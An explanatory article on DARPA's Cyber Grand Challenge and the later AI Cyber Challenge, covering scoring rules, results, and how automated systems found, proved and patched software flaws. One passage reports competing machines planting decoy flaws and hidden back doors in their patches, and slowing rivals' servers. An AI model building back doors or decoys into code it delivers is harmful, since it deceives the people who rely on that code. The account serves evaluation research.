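The qualifier ran from noon Eastern time on 3 June 2015 until noon the next day. Teams could download the encrypted programs in advance. DARPA then released the key, a sentence about what separates winners from losers "at the grandmaster level", in keeping with Walker's comparison with chess.

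The machines received 131 unfamiliar programs, some with recordings of ordinary network traffic that gave hints about what the program did. For each program, a machine could return a replacement and a proof of vulnerability. Teams could submit as often as they liked, and only the latest valid submission counted. Scoring could not begin until the event ended because the scorers had to run the competitors' proofs against all the replacements.

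Five challenge sets were only diagnostic and did not count towards the ranking. An organiser who drops results after seeing them can change who wins, so DARPA published the list of excluded sets in encrypted form on 2 June so that nobody could suspect it of this later. In October it released the password, and anybody could decrypt the list and confirm that DARPA had chosen the sets beforehand. The builders did not know which sets were on the list, so their machines had to attempt every set.

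To reach the final, competitors needed a high score, a successful site visit and a technical paper describing their machine, due in March 2015. One competitor feared that the organisers would use the papers to write programs that defeated particular approaches. DARPA replied that it would not show the papers to the people writing the challenges.

### The seven finalists

Of the 104 registered teams, at least 13 submitted work, since MIT Lincoln Laboratory's archive of the contest holds the submissions of the top 13. The top seven went on to the final:

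| Track | Finalists |
|---|---|
| Proposal track | CodeJitsu (University of California, Berkeley), ForAllSecure, TECHx (GrammaTech and the University of Virginia) |
| Open track | CSDS, DeepRed, Disekt, Shellphish |

Under the rules, each of the four open-track finalists was due the $750,000 prize.

Three of the seven funded teams reached the final, compared with four of the 97 or so others. This difference does not show how much the money helped, because DARPA had picked the funded teams for the quality of their proposals, and many of the others may have registered without building a working machine. The open track still supplied more than half the finalists, which supports the case for offering a prize alongside contracts.

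Walker presented the contest's first year at a USENIX conference in Washington in August 2015. In his abstract, written before the qualifier, he treated the contest as an experiment with a setup, measurements and results. He promised a statistical analysis of which automatic defences had worked and how often, checked by taking the submissions apart. He also said the contest gave the prototypes "a league of their own". The qualifier could not test his forecast that the prototypes would fall short of expert analysts, because no human team attacked or repaired the same programs under the same conditions.

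## The 2016 final, what its rules rewarded, and what a later contest changed

In the qualifier, each machine worked through the programs alone and DARPA scored the results afterwards. In the final, on 4 August 2016, the seven remaining machines attacked one another for almost ten hours in front of an audience of 5,000. The infrastructure team kept the formula, availability × security × evaluation, but measured each factor differently and summed the scores over rounds as well as challenge sets.

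### Ninety-six rounds

Price and colleagues count 96 rounds in the final. *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, by the finalist Team Shellphish (2017), gives 95, probably because DARPA numbered the rounds from 0 to 95 in its data. Each round lasted at least five minutes, usually with 15 challenge sets in play, and each set stayed in play for at least ten rounds. DARPA used 82 sets in all.

In any round, a machine could aim a proof of vulnerability at a particular rival, replace its own copy of a program, or change the rules of its network filter, which inspected incoming traffic and could block it. The referee's systems launched all the attacks, up to ten per round against each rival's copy of a program. The three factors now worked as follows:

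- **Security** was 2 if no rival's proof succeeded against the program in that round, and 1 if any did.
- **Evaluation** was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the machine's own proof defeated. A proof that worked against two of them gave 1.33.
- **Availability** still depended on the worst problem, but the free allowance for extra time or memory fell from 10% to 5%, and for file size from 40% to 20%. The team also began to measure elapsed time by the clock, because a slow network filter delays a program's answers without using any of the program's own processor time.

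The published scores multiply the result by 100, so a challenge set was worth at most 400 points per round.

In the final, the challenge authors' reference proofs no longer counted. Price and colleagues expected machines to keep changing their programs in response to attacks, which would probably stop the proofs from working. As a result of the change in scoring, an unrepaired program, which had scored zero in the qualifier, earned the full security score in every round in which nobody broke it.

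When a machine submitted a repair, either a replacement binary or new filter rules, DARPA showed it to the rivals and waited one round before running it. During that round the program's availability was 0, and so was its score. The designers wanted to imitate the harm that downtime does in real networks, and to discourage machines from defending themselves by constantly replacing programs.

### What a repair cost

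Suppose a challenge set is in play for ten rounds, and the machine has a perfect patch but no working proof of its own, so its evaluation score is 1.

| | A rival's attack would succeed in every round | Nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Replace the program at once | 0 + 9 × 2 = 18 | 0 + 9 × 2 = 18 |

A machine that repairs a program early loses a round worth 2 points and saves 1 point for every attack the repair stops, so it gains only if the repair stops more than two attacks. If it waits until a rival has broken the program, the lost round is worth only 1 point.

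Rivals proved only 20 of the 82 challenge sets vulnerable. On the other 62, even a perfect repair lost points. Price and colleagues conclude that machines should have repaired a program only after a successful attack. Team Shellphish agreed in principle but found this hard to do. DARPA told each machine how its programs had crashed, but a crash did not show that an attack had succeeded, and replaying the recorded traffic to check was unreliable.

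Team Shellphish had guessed that rivals would break about 70% of the sets, roughly the share that machines had crashed in the qualifier. Early repair would have made sense at that rate, but a crash no longer counted as proof in the final, and the actual share was 24%. The team's machine, Mechanical Phish, produced patches for 78 of the 82 sets. It had to withdraw ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much, and a timing bug made it submit some patches more than once. The team estimated that it lost about 17,000 points from downtime alone.

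### The scores

| Machine | Team | Points | Sets it broke | Sets on which rivals broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | DeepRed | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

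Mechanical Phish broke the most sets and lost the fewest, yet finished third. Mayhem won the $2 million although a fault kept it offline for most of the second half. Its last successful attack came in round 49. From round 50 to the end, it scored within about 300 points of what a machine doing nothing would have earned, so it won because of the lead it had built before the fault. By Team Shellphish's count, Mayhem had replaced only ten programs.

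### The machine that did nothing

After the contest, Team Shellphish calculated the score an entry would have earned if it had connected and then stopped playing. Shellphish assumed that once any team had broken a challenge set, the idle machine would have lost its security bonus on that set in every later round. Even so, the machine would have scored 255,678 points, enough for third place and $750,000.

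A slightly different method gives much the same answer. DARPA's published data cover 1,422 combinations of a challenge set and a round, and in 259 of them at least one proof succeeded against some team. An idle machine that lost its bonus only in those 259 cases would have scored 258,500 and also finished third. Both calculations could overstate how well the idle machine would have done. Teams may have held back proofs that no longer worked on repaired programs but would have worked on an untouched one, though Team Shellphish doubted that this happened often, since Mayhem had repaired so little. Both calculations also leave the other teams' scores unchanged, although attackers would have easily gained points from an undefended machine.

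The claim therefore holds up well, but the rules did reward defence a little. A machine that repaired every set perfectly as soon as it appeared, and never attacked anyone, would have lost 82 rounds to downtime and scored about 268,000, which was enough for second place and 9,500 more than it would have scored by doing nothing. It would have lost less on the 62 unbroken sets than it gained on the other 20. The margin was thin, however, and the real machines' repairs were not good enough to earn it. Team Shellphish estimated that Mechanical Phish would have come second if it had attacked as it did but never repaired anything, and first if it had repaired each program only after launching its own attack on it.

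Commentators disagreed about how much blame the designers deserved. In *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Iannacone and Bridges (2019) took the episode as a warning that reducing security to one number can reward bad behaviour, but they allowed that the score might have been right if automated patching at the time did more harm than good. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, defended DARPA, arguing that the outcome was hard to foresee and depended on the scores that teams happened to achieve.

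That defence is partly right, because Price and colleagues could not have known how few programs the machines would break. But the formula plainly gave an untouched, unbroken program 2 points a round, and they had tested their scoring against an imaginary team that did nothing. In their 2018 review, they accept that keeping the reference proofs might have given teams more reason to defend and would have shown more of the patching ability seen in the qualifier. With those proofs, an idle machine would have risked losing points on every planted flaw, including those that no competitor found.

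### Other surprises

The designers had expected teams to shift work onto the network filters, and had added clock time to the score to stop them. Most teams avoided filters because they could not predict the penalty. The few filters in use were simple and cut off connections whose data looked like a reference to the flag page. The final therefore showed little about network defence, one of the contest's five Areas of Excellence.

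Clock time also proved hard to measure consistently. A tiny delay in the network or operating system can make a program that finishes in a fraction of a second appear much slower. The infrastructure team got repeatable results only after switching its operating system from Linux to FreeBSD and tuning its systems carefully. Team Shellphish still found differences in the first round of each challenge set, before anyone could have changed the program, with average availability ranging from 0.9985 for Jima to 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish. The team argued that if those two had swapped luck, the effect would have been larger than the gap between second and third place, though it could not have changed Mayhem's win.

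Programs on the same machine could also slow each other down. After Mechanical Phish repaired one program in round 39, the measured performance of all its other repaired programs collapsed, and it withdrew every repair. It scored 3,808 points over rounds 40 to 42, when an idle machine would have scored 8,700. Team Shellphish listed this among the difficulties with the scoring. Price and colleagues describe similar cases as self-inflicted, because one badly repaired program used up the processor it shared with the others. Once its attack on a rival's program had scored, one team sent that program into an endless loop to slow down everything else on the rival's server. The designers did not measure whether this worked.

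There was no penalty for attacking, so some teams launched attacks even when they had no working proof. One machine guessed at the contents of the flag page and was right once, but at least twice it replaced a working proof with a guess that failed.

The performance limits also failed to stop teams from adding generic defences. Many challenge binaries were small, so DARPA had padded them with an embedded PDF file and a calculation that ran over it, neither of which affected what the program did. Teams discovered this in rehearsals, stripped out the padding and used the freed resources for generic defences. As a result, many replacement binaries used fewer resources than the originals, and teams could protect a whole program without finding its flaw.

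Consensus evaluation, the central idea in Walker's 2013 slides, produced the most unexpected behaviour. Rivals could study each repair, but Price and colleagues found no evidence that any machine exploited a flaw that a rival had accidentally introduced. Team Shellphish had considered the repaired programs too dangerous to analyse in depth, because teams could include code that crashed or clogged a rival's tools.

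Some teams planted flaws on purpose. One added an easy decoy to most of its patches. The decoy appeared to work in common analysis tools but was unreachable on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Others hid back doors in case a competitor copied their patches, although nobody fielded a copy that contained one. Publishing the patches may have discouraged weak ones that depended on secrecy. Teams were allowed to see each other's patches mainly so that they would find mistakes in them, but the final gave little evidence that they would.

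### What Walker claimed

Three weeks before the final, Walker said he did not expect any machine to beat the human teams at DEF CON that year, but that even "a clear proof of concept for autonomous cyber defense" would be revolutionary (Edwards, 2016, *DARPA to Hold Cyber Grand Challenge in August; Mike Walker Comments*). Mayhem later played in the human contest at DEF CON and finished last, consistent with Walker's forecast.

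After the final, Walker said in a DARPA statement that the contest had given "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". He compared it to the Wright brothers' short first flight. The machines found flaws in unfamiliar programs, proved them and repaired some of them without human help, so his claim is fair for each of those steps. It is less convincing for defence as a whole, because five of the seven machines scored less than an idle machine would have.

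Walker described the limits more specifically in his remarks to the audience, which the U.S. Department of Defense reported in *DARPA*, a news story on the final. He compared the machines to Stanley, the car that won DARPA's desert race in 2005 but could not handle traffic. The contest machines ran only on a very simple research system and used enormous computing power on small programs. He said the flaws they found were less complex than those in real software, and that much engineering remained before such machines could guard a working network.

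### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the problem in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams again built cyber reasoning systems that worked without human help, but they could now use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the contest in *SoK*, using the finalists' code and the organisers' records. Many of them were on the winning team, and others were organisers or members of rival teams, so they had unusual access but also an interest in the result.

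| | 2016 final | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 82 purpose-built challenge sets, in compiled form | 48 scored projects based on 24 open-source code collections, with source code |
| Length | About 10 hours | About 143 hours |
| Live attacks on rivals | Yes | No |
| Test of a repair's security | Rivals' attacks | Proofs from the organisers and all the teams |
| Wrong submissions | No penalty for failed attacks | Reduce the score |
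| Score for doing nothing | Up to 200 points per set and round | 0 |

Most of the flaws were still artificial. To keep language models from remembering the answers, the organisers wrote 63 new flaws modelled on old ones and inserted them into real programs. The machines also found 25 previously unknown flaws and repaired 12 of them.

The new scoring put repair first. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a patch was worth up to 6 points and a proof up to 2, with the value falling to half by the deadline. A machine could earn more by correctly matching its proofs to its patches, or by judging whether a report of a suspected flaw was accurate. DARPA then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor:

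accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the machine's counted submissions that were right. With half the submissions wrong, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, so the machine loses only 6%. With four out of five wrong, it loses 41%. Proofs that caused no repeatable crash counted as wrong, as did patches that fixed nothing. A patch that failed the tests of normal function scored nothing but did not lower the multiplier, because human programmers also revise their patches after failed tests.

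The later contest kept a form of consensus evaluation. To score, a patch had to stop every known proof of the flaw, whether from the organisers or a competing team. Rivals could therefore expose an incomplete repair without seeing it, and their machines had no reason to plant decoys or back doors for each other. The organisers' proofs also tested a patch when no competitor had found the flaw. This combination is closer to the 2015 qualifier than to the 2016 final.

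Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Theori would have finished second, but the accuracy multiplier cut its score by 16.3 points for wrong submissions. Shellphish, which returned with a new machine, came fifth.

Reliability mattered at least as much as it had for Mayhem. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to machines that broke down or stalled. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably contributed to the stalls at Trail of Bits and Theori. The researchers estimate that a machine combining only standard fuzzing and a simple patching tool would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably throughout. Such a machine resembles the idle machine of 2016, except that it would have had to find and repair real errors in code.

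Automatic tests still accepted some incorrect patches. The researchers gave two general patching tools a working proof of each flaw and had experts read the patches that passed every automatic test. Between 38% and 46% of those patches were wrong, often because they hid the crash without removing its cause. The figure was 16% to 21% among the more accurate competing machines.

Language models have since improved quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite the "striking performance" of systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at finding and repairing flaws in early 2026. For future contests, they suggest better ways to check that a patch is correct, and a format in which machines again attack their competitors' patches.
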